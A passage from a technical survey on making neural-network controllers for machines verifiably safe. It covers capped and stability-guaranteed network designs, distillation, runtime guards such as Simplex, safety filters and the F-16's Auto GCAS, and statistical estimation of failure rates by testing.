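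This argument does not depend on what is inside the network. The network could have five billion parameters, work from camera images or add random noise to its calculations, and nobody would have to specify what a runway looks like. An engineer can also retrain it without redoing the proof. The cap takes very little code. Hu and colleagues, for instance, keep commands within actuator limits by passing the network's output through a hyperbolic tangent and scaling it.

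The cap also restricts the network, which can fine-tune the motion with 0.05 newton metres but can't make a large, fast correction. The linear law counteracts the network whenever their outputs conflict. The rod also may not settle exactly upright. It would if the correction shrank in proportion to the lean, as in the small-gain calculation in the third section, but that requires proving a bound on the network's slope. According to Barbara and colleagues, such small-gain proofs are generally conservative.

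### Networks that are stable for any weights

Barbara and colleagues propose a design that restricts what the network receives instead of how strongly it can act. It builds on the Youla–Kučera parametrisation, a formula for every linear controller that stabilises a given linear plant. A plant with one state variable is enough to show the mechanism:

$$x^+=1.2\,x+u+w .$$

Here w is an unknown disturbance. Without control, the state grows by 20 per cent per step. A base controller u = −0.7x gives $x^+=0.5x+w$, which is stable. The network adds a command q, so u = −0.7x + q.

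The controller also predicts the next state from its model, as 1.2x + u, and subtracts the prediction from the measurement:

$$s=x^+-(1.2\,x+u)=w .$$

The network receives only this difference, which Barbara and colleagues call a "surprise". The surprise equals the disturbance, so the network's commands don't affect its later inputs. There is therefore no feedback loop through the network that could become unstable, however strongly the network reacts.

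The network must still be stable by itself, and a network with memory may not be. A memory that follows $m^+=a\,m+s$ fades only if $a$ lies between −1 and 1. Setting $a=\tanh(p)$ ensures this for every real number $p$, so a training program can adjust $p$ freely. *Recurrent equilibrium networks* apply the same idea to networks with memory and many neurons. A formula turns any list of numbers into weights that satisfy a matrix inequality, which guarantees that the memory fades. Every controller produced during training is therefore stabilising.

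For linear plants, this design limits the choice of controller very little. Barbara and colleagues prove that it includes every controller, linear or not, that makes the closed loop contracting and keeps its response to disturbances in proportion to their size. The same holds for nonlinear plants if the controller measures the whole state exactly.

The guarantee depends on the model, however. Suppose the real plant responds to commands 10 per cent more strongly than the model predicts. The surprise becomes

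$$s=0.1\,u+w ,$$

so the network now reacts partly to its own commands. If it simply multiplies the latest surprise by a number g, the loop is stable only for g between about −6.5 and 8.3. With an exact model every g is safe. Doyle's counterexample exposed the same weakness in linear controllers with a Kalman filter.

Limiting the network's gain restores the guarantee. In the example, the rest of the loop returns at most 0.154 times what the network sends out, so any stable network with a Lipschitz constant below 6.5 is safe, whatever its size. Barbara and colleagues give the general condition that the product of the two gains must be less than one. A less certain model therefore requires a network that reacts less strongly.

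The guarantee also weakens when the plant is nonlinear and the controller has to estimate its state. In a counterexample by Barbara and colleagues, the plant is $x^+=0.5|x|+u+w$ (leaving out a reference signal), the model is exact, and every component is stable by itself. Under a constant disturbance of 2, two runs from different starting states approach different trajectories, though both stay bounded. Whatever the network does, the prediction error halves at each step and gains at most 2 from the disturbance, so it can't exceed 4 in the long run.

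The theorems also require a base controller that keeps the loop stable whatever command the network adds. No controller can do this for the pendulum with a motor limited to 0.2 newton metres, so the network's command would need a limit as well.

### A small copy of a large controller

*Distillation* means training a small controller to imitate a large one, then verifying and using the small one. The ACAS Xu networks, which imitate a lookup table, are an example. Several controllers in the 2026 reachability competition are also imitations. For example, Sasaki and colleagues report that the unicycle's network learned from an optimising controller and that the airplane's learned by copying recorded commands. A small copy can still be wrong, and the airplane's network is.

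The copy can also be a *decision tree*, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the lean is above 0.1 radians, and ends in a command. A tree with at most ten tests on any path has at most 1,024 endings, whereas a layer of 50 ReLUs with twelve inputs can have 10¹¹ linear pieces. If each test involves one variable, each ending covers a box of states, a shape that suits reachability programs.

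A decision tree whose leaves each output a fixed torque can't make the pendulum settle upright. Near upright, a fixed torque balances the rod at only one angle, and any deviation from that angle grows. The leaf that covers the upright target must therefore use a linear control law, and the short proof from the second section applies there.

A copy is least reliable in states missing from its training examples, and its own small errors can lead it into them. A common remedy is to run the copy, record the states it reaches, and use the large controller's command in each as a new training example. Very simple copies may still fail on hard tasks. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020), linear controllers trained by imitation did reasonably well on some of the MuJoCo robots but were not competitive on the four-legged robot and the humanoid within a reasonable training time.

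A proof about the copy doesn't by itself cover the original. If the two controllers' commands never differed by more than a known ε, the calculation for the capped network would extend the proof to the original, but proving that bound requires analyzing the large network. If the original works from camera images, a tree that uses twelve state variables also needs a separate way to estimate them, with a bound on the estimation error.

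### Training for tight bounds

The least restrictive option is to change how the network is trained, leaving its size and role alone. Two networks can issue nearly the same commands and still differ greatly in how tightly a program can bound them. In the third section, for example, the correction 0.05|θ| passed a stability check when written with three copies of a small network and failed with four. The training method of Shi and colleagues, from the previous section, favors networks that are easier to bound.

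The 2026 competition includes a direct comparison of two training methods. A robot starts near (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle and be within half a unit of the origin in each direction after six seconds, or 30 control steps. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. One comes from standard reinforcement learning, which uses individual states, and the other from *set-based training*, which represents the uncertainty around each state as a set and adjusts the weights using the whole set.

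| Program | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | proved, 412 s | proved, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | proved, 135 s (640 starting boxes) | proved, 22 s (25 starting boxes) |
| JuliaReach | not proved | proved, 8 s |
| immrax (continuous control) | no result | proved, 33 s (225 starting boxes) |

Both networks meet the specification, so an engineer who only ran simulations would see little reason to prefer the second. But CORA needed repeated splitting to prove the first, and an engineer using only JuliaReach would have no proof of it. The comparison covers one pair of networks on one task, and it measures how hard they are to verify, not how quickly or smoothly they steer. It therefore doesn't address the usual worry that a network trained to respond gently to small changes will also respond too gently when it needs to act fast.

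Training for robustness doesn't replace the proof either. The same competition has two controllers for a double pendulum, labelled "less robust" and "more robust". CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the less robust one meets its specification, while three programs showed that the more robust one violates its own. The second specification has tighter limits on angles and speeds, so the results don't rank the controllers, but anyone relying on the label alone would have been misled.

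Training can also use the conditions that the finished network must satisfy. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch sketches a framework that adds the safety margin of a control envelope to the training score. In the cruise-control example from the previous section, holding speed at a gap of 42.5 metres leaves a margin of 0.5 metres, while accelerating leaves −0.3 metres. The network gets a lower score as soon as it commands acceleration, without having to cause a crash in simulation. Mitsch aims for a network that passes verification more often and needs fewer corrections from a runtime guard.

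### How much a network gains

These restrictions matter only if an unrestricted network performs better, and published comparisons can exaggerate its lead. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) compared how well a neural network and a *geometric controller* flew a simulated drone along curved paths. The network had three layers of 256 neurons each, while the geometric controller was a fixed nonlinear formula with eight adjustable gains.

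Kunapuli and colleagues list four earlier studies that compared neural-network controllers with classical ones. In all four, training had optimised the network for a stated score, but nobody had tuned the classical controller for that score. Engineers commonly set a classical controller's gains by hand, often for hovering. In one of the studies, the network had also trained on following paths, while the classical controller had not been tuned for them and made poorer use of information about the path ahead. Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences. They tuned the classical controller's eight gains with an automatic search that used the network's training score and the same kinds of path, and they gave both controllers the next ten points of the path.

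Over 1,000 runs, the average position error was 12 centimetres for the network and 16 for the formula. For a drone with a fixed arm, the errors were 12 and 14 centimetres, and the formula had a slightly higher overall score. The network recovered faster from a disturbed start but kept a small error afterwards, while the formula's error went to zero.

A ball-catching test made the network's advantage much clearer:

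| Time to reach the ball | Network | Geometric controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 s | 65% caught | 30% caught |
| 1.09 s | 100% | 37% |
| 1.53 s | 100% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 99% | 97% |

A second network received the same measurements as the formula and also caught far more balls when time was short. Kunapuli and colleagues therefore suspect that the formula's structure causes the gap, because it first computes a desired acceleration and then turns the drone to produce it. If they are right, a classical controller with a different structure might close part of the gap.

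The network also depended more on an accurate simulator. Kunapuli and colleagues tested both controllers in a simulation that included motor delays and limits. The network's average error was 86 centimetres when it had been trained without those delays and limits, and 16 when it had been trained with them. The formula's error was 23 centimetres when tuned without them and 18 when tuned with them. All these tests were in simulation, so they can't show how much of the network's lead would remain on a real drone.

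On this evidence, a neural network is worth the extra verification work when a second or so of fast motion decides the outcome and the simulator is accurate. For a machine that mostly operates near a steady condition, a linear controller with a few well-tuned gains may perform as well. The table summarizes the choice.

| Design | What one can prove | What the proof relies on | Cost in performance | After retraining |
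|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear law | stability and margins for unlimited time, if the plant is near-linear | bounds on the plant's errors | slower response in fast or strongly nonlinear motion | repeat a short calculation |
| Linear law plus capped network | the state stays in a known region, whatever the network does | the linear proof and the cap | no large corrections by the network | proof still holds |
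| Network stable for any weights | stability for every setting of the weights | an accurate model and a stabilising base controller | weaker reactions if the model is uncertain | proof still holds |
| Small copy of a large controller | what reachability or a certificate can show for the copy | a plant model and a few measured inputs | errors in the copy | verify again |
| Network trained for tight bounds | the same, with less computation | a plant model and a sound verifier | possibly gentler responses | verify again |
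| Unrestricted large network | usually nothing about the closed loop | a runtime guard or testing instead | none from the design itself | test again |

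## Guarding an unverified controller while it runs

Engineers can protect a machine controlled by a large, unrestricted network by adding a *runtime guard*, a small verified component that checks each of the network's commands and overrides any that could lead to an accident. The cap in the previous section limited the network to a fraction of the motor's torque in every state. A guard lets the network use the actuators' full range in most states and takes over only near the edge of a region that the engineer has proved safe.

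### A monitor, a backup and a switch

The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a monitor that checks for imminent violations of a safety limit, a backup controller that supplies a safe command, and a switch that chooses between the backup and the primary controller. The primary controller can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and set of brakes.

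The proof needs a set S of states that contains no failures. Let $\pi_b$ be the backup controller and d any disturbance within stated bounds. Before the machine runs, the engineer proves that

$$f(x,\pi_b(x),d)\in S\quad\text{for every }x\in S\text{ and every permitted }d,$$

so the backup can keep the machine inside S forever. While the machine runs, the switch passes on the network's command u only if $f(x,u,d)$ lies in S for every permitted d. Otherwise it sends $\pi_b(x)$. Either way the next state is in S, and the same argument applies at the next step.

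As with the capped network, the proof holds regardless of the network's size or training, because it depends on the network only through u. For a quadrotor, u is four numbers, so the check takes the same time for any network. If the network is too slow, the switch sends the backup's command when the deadline passes. The guard needs its own protected memory and processor time, because a fault in the network's software could otherwise overwrite or delay it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as separating a controller's capability from its authority.

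The set S usually comes from one of the methods in earlier sections. For the pendulum with the 0.2 newton metre motor, the linear law could be the backup and the region V₂ ≤ 0.04 could be S, once the engineer has redone the proof for that region with torque held constant between samples.

### Stopping before an obstacle

For example, a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A neural network chooses the acceleration every 0.1 seconds and can request up to 2 m/s². The backup is full braking at 6 m/s². From speed v the car needs v²/12 metres to stop, so S contains the states in which the gap is at least that long.

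At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 33.3 metres, but a guard that waits until then is too late. The network may accelerate for one more step before the next check, and the car has to be able to stop after that step too. The gap must therefore be at least

$$vT+\tfrac12aT^2+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}=2.00+0.01+34.00\approx 36\text{ metres},$$

with T = 0.1, a = 2 and B = 6. Above 36 metres every command the network can give is safe for another step. At 36 metres the guard has to intervene if the network is still accelerating.

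Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control envelope is based on the same inequality, but a guard only has to evaluate it for one state and one command at a time. Mitsch describes ModelPlex, a tool that derives such runtime checks from a safety proof. The resulting formulas contain only arithmetic on measured values, so a small computer can evaluate them at every step.

If the road is slippery and the tyres can manage only B = 3 m/s², the required gap is 70 metres. The guard's formula still uses B = 6, so the guard starts braking 36 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at 13.6 m/s (49 km/h). The guard has worked as designed and the theorem behind it is still correct, but the theorem assumes braking of 6 m/s², which the tyres can't achieve on this road.

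The proof no longer assumes anything about the network, but it assumes a good deal about everything else. The guard must receive the right gap and speed, the plant must respond within the stated limits, and the backup must be able to recover from every state in S. Engineers can widen each allowance, at the price of earlier intervention:

| What the guard allows for | Gap at which it must intervene |
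|---|---|
| Braking of 6 m/s², perfect sensors, instant brakes | 36 m |
| A distance reading up to 2 m too long | 38 m |
| Brakes that take 0.3 s to act | 42 m |
| Braking of only 3 m/s² | 70 m |
| All three | 78 m |

Mitsch notes that ModelPlex monitors can also check the assumptions themselves, by testing whether the surroundings behave as the model predicts. In the car, such a monitor would compare the measured deceleration with the expected 6 m/s². But coasting or accelerating gently provides little evidence about the brakes. If the car first brakes hard at 36 metres, the monitor detects the slippery road too late, because the car already needs 67 metres to stop. To avoid this, the engineer would have to test the brakes lightly beforehand, use another source of information about the road, or always assume the worst.

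The car has an obvious safe state, which is standing still, although stopping on a level crossing may be unsafe. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its backup has to keep flying it.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A Simplex switch replaces the network's command completely. A *safety filter* adjusts it, and only as far as necessary. The usual form uses a barrier function h, which is negative at every unsafe state, and solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

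$$\min_{u\in U}\ \tfrac12\lVert u-u_{\text{net}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x).$$

Here $u_{\text{net}}$ is the network's command, U is the set of commands the actuators can carry out, and γ > 0 sets how quickly the state may approach the boundary. If $u_{\text{net}}$ satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged; otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that does. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the formulation without actuator limits, which has an explicit solution. For most machines $\dot h$ depends linearly on u, so the problem is a *quadratic program* with one unknown per command. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applied such programs to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping with actuator limits.

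For the braking car, take h to be the gap minus the stopping distance, h = p − v²/12. Its rate of change is −v − va/6, so the condition becomes

$$a\le-6+\frac{6\gamma h}{v}.$$

With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter allows the full acceleration of 2 m/s² when the gap is 60 metres or more. At 53 metres it allows no acceleration, at 43 metres it requires braking at 3 m/s², and at 33.3 metres it requires full braking at 6 m/s². The ride is gentler than with the switch, but the filter starts interfering 24 metres earlier. A larger γ delays the interference, but γ can't be raised indefinitely because the condition assumes that the command changes continuously. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 20 per second, a car with half a metre to spare could lose a metre before the next command.

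*Predictive safety filters* do not need a barrier function for the whole operating range. At each step, a program tests a short plan that begins with the network's command and ends in a safe state. For the car, the plan might be the network's acceleration for 0.1 seconds followed by full braking to a standstill. If the plan passes, the car carries out its first step and the program stores the rest. If the next plan fails, the car follows the stored one.

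With this method, checking at run time can also replace verifying the backup in advance, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In their simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The program must finish each test within one control step, though, and the test is reliable only if its model is accurate.

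Guards can also operate during training, when a network makes most of its mistakes. In *shielding*, a guard blocks unsafe actions while the network learns by trial and error, so the training can take place on a real machine. Mitsch points out that the network can then learn only from actions already shown to be correct, so it never discovers a better manoeuvre outside that set.

### Late, restless and stuck

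Several things can go wrong even when the network, the backup and the switch all work as specified, and the timing of the switch is the most delicate. If the guard in the example braked at exactly the stopping distance, 33.3 metres, the car could travel 2 metres past that point before the next check and hit the obstacle at 4.9 m/s. Similarly, the Gripen's warning for saturated control surfaces appeared only after the pilot had lost control.

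Returning control to the network also causes problems. If the car is following another one and the network keeps commanding acceleration, the guard brakes until the situation is safe, the network accelerates again, and the cycle repeats, possibly several times a second. This *chattering* wears out the brakes, and real brakes may never reach full pressure before the next release. The usual remedy is to return control only after the safety margin is well above the level that triggered the guard.

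According to Phan, Grosu and colleagues in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the backup in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. This prevents chattering, but a single false alarm permanently disables the network. Their design returns control to the network and retrains it on the situations that triggered the override. They tested it on systems including a rover among obstacles and an artificial pancreas. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows the backup to hand back control, provided the system is both safe and stable.

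Sometimes no command satisfies a filter's conditions. Suppose the engineer replaces the stopping-distance rule with a simpler one that keeps the car at least two seconds from the obstacle, so h = p − 2v. At 20 m/s and 40 metres, h is zero and the condition requires a ≤ −10 m/s². The brakes can deliver only 6 m/s², so the optimisation problem has no solution, although the car could stop with almost 7 metres to spare. Two reasonable rules can also conflict, for instance if one requires braking at 4 m/s² or more because of the obstacle ahead and the other allows at most 3 m/s² because a lorry is close behind.

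The engineer therefore has to show beforehand that a permitted command exists in every state the machine can reach. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, provide tests for this for linear plants with linear safety limits. They also identify conflicts that no choice of the filter's gains can remove. For nonlinear plants, showing that a permitted command always exists can be as hard as finding the barrier function.

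A safety filter can keep a machine safe but leave it stuck. If a drone's target lies directly behind a pillar, the network commands the drone to fly straight ahead, and the filter removes the part of the motion that leads into the pillar. No motion is left, so the drone hovers in front of the pillar indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless cycles and unbounded trajectories.

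### Too much caution

The easiest way to make a guard safe is to make it intervene early, but then the network has little effect on how the system behaves. Many drivers stay about two seconds behind the car ahead, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. A guard that treats every car ahead as a stationary obstacle and assumes a slippery road would require a gap of 70 metres, so the network would rarely be in control in traffic.

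Incomplete proofs have the same effect. For example, a guard based on the pendulum's proven region has to keep the rod out of many states from which it could probably recover.

Better calculations can recover some of this. During operation, real-time reachability computes which states the machine could enter from its present state, so the guard need not rely on one worst-case region fixed in advance. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a barrier function to derive switching rules that need little computation, and tests them on a simulated microgrid, a small local electricity network. The rules kept the microgrid safe when an attacker manipulated the neural network's inputs. They handed over to the backup only shortly before a violation became unavoidable, which leaves little room for errors in the model.

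Making the guard more cautious doesn't help against a fault it shares with the network. If both use the same radar and the radar misses the obstacle, the guard computes a large safety margin and lets the network continue. On the racing drone, a guard that used the same state estimate as the network would have been wrong whenever the accelerometers reached their limit. A guard also doesn't react to dangers that its rule leaves out. The braking rule has no term for a cyclist approaching from the side or for a lorry behind.

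### The F-16's ground-collision guard

The most successful runtime guard in use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the unverified primary controller. Auto GCAS protects against pilots flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which can happen when they lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented or concentrate too much on a target.

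The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, according to *Auto GCAS*, a description by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. It acts at the last instant without pilot input, though the pilot can override it, and then returns control to the pilot. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* reports on two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada in 2020. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up.

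NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), published on 2 December, quotes the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division as saying the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) had counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft by July 2020. The newer figures match those on Lockheed Martin's undated web page, so they may be a few years old. They also leave out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary pull-ups.

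False activations were nevertheless a central concern in the design. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision comes last because pilots can turn the system off, and will lose its protection if frequent interruptions lead them to do so.

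To find out how late the system could act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated their anxiety so that the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. A guard has to act after an automatic pull-up stops being a nuisance but while it can still succeed. This interval is called the *nuisance budget*. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the accidents in the historical record. This statistical target is weaker than the Simplex theorem's claim, which covers every state in S.

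Air Combat Command reports that, before the system entered service, AFRL's tests produced 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat aid. A network trained with a guard in place could similarly learn to rely on it if the network's score doesn't penalise interventions.

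The system relies on GPS and terrain data, and it has no rule for avoiding other aircraft, although AFRL attributes about 24 per cent of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions. A combined system for avoiding both ground and mid-air collisions performed well in flight tests, but AFRL said that it still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft.

When a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan had ordered Auto GCAS but not yet installed it. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence, because Auto GCAS gets its data from the mission computer it shares with the rest of the aircraft and can't act if that computer fails. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

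### A similar guard for light aircraft

False activations are easier to measure for a related guard that NASA developed for smaller aircraft. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version tuned for the Cessna 172, a common four-seat aeroplane. It prevented 98.45 per cent of the collisions in more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. Many of the failures occurred near stalling speed in steep mountains, where a light aircraft has little ability to climb.

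They then replayed recorded tracks of more than 8,000 real flights through the guard. The guard would have taken over unnecessarily at least once in 34 per cent of them. Most of these activations happened near airports, where a normal landing looks much like an approaching collision. The guard already suppressed activations in rectangular zones around known runways. In one month's data, these zones raised the share of flights with no activation from 40 to 66 per cent. Pilots who practised emergency landings still triggered the guard.

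Ground collisions are so rare that almost every intervention by this version would be unnecessary, and an unexpected pull-up during a landing is dangerous. The figures come from reconstructed flights, because the recorded tracks lack the bank angle and don't account for wind, so the rate in a real cockpit could differ. Still, a high protection rate in simulated emergencies is weak evidence that the guard would be tolerable in use.

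Hook and colleagues describe the guard using the architecture in ASTM F3269, an industry standard for limiting the behaviour of complex aircraft functions at run time. ASTM International first published it for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended it to aircraft systems in general in 2021. The standard sets out the guard's parts and how they should fit together, but the engineer still has to supply the safe set, the backup and evidence for both.

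### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16, has flown with neural networks as its primary controller. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began flying learned agents in it in December 2022. In September 2023 the agents flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

The aircraft was designed as a flying simulator. Experimental software runs separately from the normal flight controls, and the aircraft returns to those controls if the software exceeds set limits. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the agents. DARPA said in April 2024 that the pilots never had to during the dogfights.

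Over 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. No team could have repeated a full verification of the agents at that pace, but limits that don't depend on the agents' software can stay the same from one version to the next. However, 21 flights is a short record, and the final safeguard was a trained pilot ready to switch the agents off.

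## Estimating failure rates by testing

Even if all 21 flights of the X-62A had gone perfectly, they would be too few to rule out a failure rate of 13 per cent per flight. This figure comes from a formula that applies to any controller, since a tester only has to run the machine and count failures. The same formula gives the amount of testing needed to support a stronger claim. The claims common in aviation would require more testing than anyone can do.

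### Runs without a failure

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of all runs, and the runs are independent. It succeeds n times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs a series so long that a controller with failure rate p would pass it at most 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n\le0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac3p .$$

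The last step uses ln 0.05 = −2.996 and the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. For a machine that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of T hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Requiring this chance to be at most 0.05 gives T ≥ 3/λ.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| fails in fewer than 1 run in 10 | 29 runs |
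| fewer than 1 run in 100 | 299 runs |
| fewer than 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 runs |
| less than once in a million hours | 3 million hours (342 years) |
| less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |

If the test plan allows one failure, about 4,740 runs are needed to support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level means that a controller worse than claimed would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that the controller being tested has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the claim.

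Tests on real robots are usually much shorter. *HAF-VLA* (2026) reports ten runs per method and task. For a method that never succeeded, it gives a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 28 per cent for the true success rate. By the same calculation, a robot that succeeded in all ten runs could still fail more than a quarter of the time.

### The one-in-a-billion target

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this limit is less extreme than it seems. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flown for 30 years, it allows about a one-in-ten chance of a single such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement they quote excluded software faults, and they considered it unreasonable to exempt software where engineers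 quantify every other risk.

They also concluded that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for some period without failure should give it an even chance of running that long again before it fails. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours must therefore watch a billion hours first or start with strong reasons to trust the system. A good record with earlier products adds little. If a development method has succeeded in ten out of ten projects, the same kind of calculation still leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next project will miss the target.

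Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, examined ways to shorten the test. It assumed a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't shorten the test enough. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input was 98 per cent after the first repair and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. At that pace the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults cause failures less and less often.

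They thought running the tests faster than real time would be useful only for slow systems, because a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. Cheap computing has weakened that part of the argument. A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. But these tests would measure the controller's failure rate in the simulator, and nobody has shown a simulator to be accurate to one event in a billion hours.

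### Why a linear controller needs so few tests

A linear controller obeys superposition, so two measurements determine both of the pendulum's gains, and the proof from the second section then covers every starting angle. We know the controller is linear from its design, and no number of test runs could replace that knowledge. Linearity also let engineers judge the X-29's margins from a few measurements in flight.

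Other branches of engineering rely on continuity. For example, a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will also carry 20. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this property. Specific combinations of events trigger its failures, with no identifiable stress building up beforehand.

The pendulum controller with one faulty neuron, from the third section, recovers the rod from 38 degrees but drops it from 39. If the rod starts beyond 39 degrees in one run in 10,000, the controller has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 2,995 random tests. The claim that it fails in fewer than one run in 1,000 would be true, but the test results would not be evidence that it can recover from large leans.

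### Making failures more common

Testers can learn more from each run by making dangerous situations more frequent and then correcting for it, a method called *importance sampling*. Let P(x) be the probability of a run x in normal use and Q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure counts with the weight w = P/Q, and the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{\text{failed runs}}w(x_i).$$

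For the faulty pendulum, the tester could start half of the runs beyond 39 degrees. Each failure then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A thousand runs produce about 500 failures, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. A thousand ordinary runs would probably produce no failures.

The estimate is right on average for any Q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, provided the tester knows P. A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, therefore derive a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − β:

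$$p\le\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}\,w_{\max}.$$

Here $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results and $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. Drawing a fixed share of the runs from normal conditions keeps $w_{\max}$ small. For a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables and a conventional controller, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent from ordinary sampling and a true failure rate of about 1.37 per cent. The gain is small because ordinary sampling easily finds failures this common.

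The bound is less useful for very rare failures because its last term is never zero. At 95 per cent confidence, it can't fall below about 8.6/n, almost three times the 3/n of the zero-failure formula. Importance sampling can estimate a rate of one in a billion from far fewer than a billion runs, but this bound can't certify that rate from so few.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to Autoware, an open-source driving system far too large for formal tools. The other cars in the simulator imitate human drivers, including their errors, and crash with each other at close to the real human rate of three crashes per million miles. At critical moments, the program picks the car most likely to hit Autoware and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. About 3,500 laps of a simulated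 test track gave an estimate for Autoware of 0.003 crashes per mile, a thousand times the human rate.

At that rate, Autoware crashes about once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulation would also have found crashes. A car as safe as a human driver would be a harder test of the method, because the zero-failure formula would require about a million miles without a crash.

Over long runs, the weights can vary so widely that a few runs dominate the average. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) computes each weight as a product of one ratio per time step. If every ratio is either 0.9 or 1.1, the product after 500 steps can lie anywhere between 10⁻²³ and 10²⁰. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lets the test distribution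 depend on the current state and reports more accurate estimates than earlier methods on four systems.

*Subset simulation* splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For a crash with a one-in-a-million chance, the stages might be six ever smaller distances to the car ahead, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached once the previous one has been. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) use such techniques for driving systems, and named the large number of variables in a traffic scene as a main limitation.

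### Searching for failures

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for failures without estimating how often they occur. A learning program controls disturbances, such as sensor noise, and scores higher when the disturbances that cause a crash are more probable.

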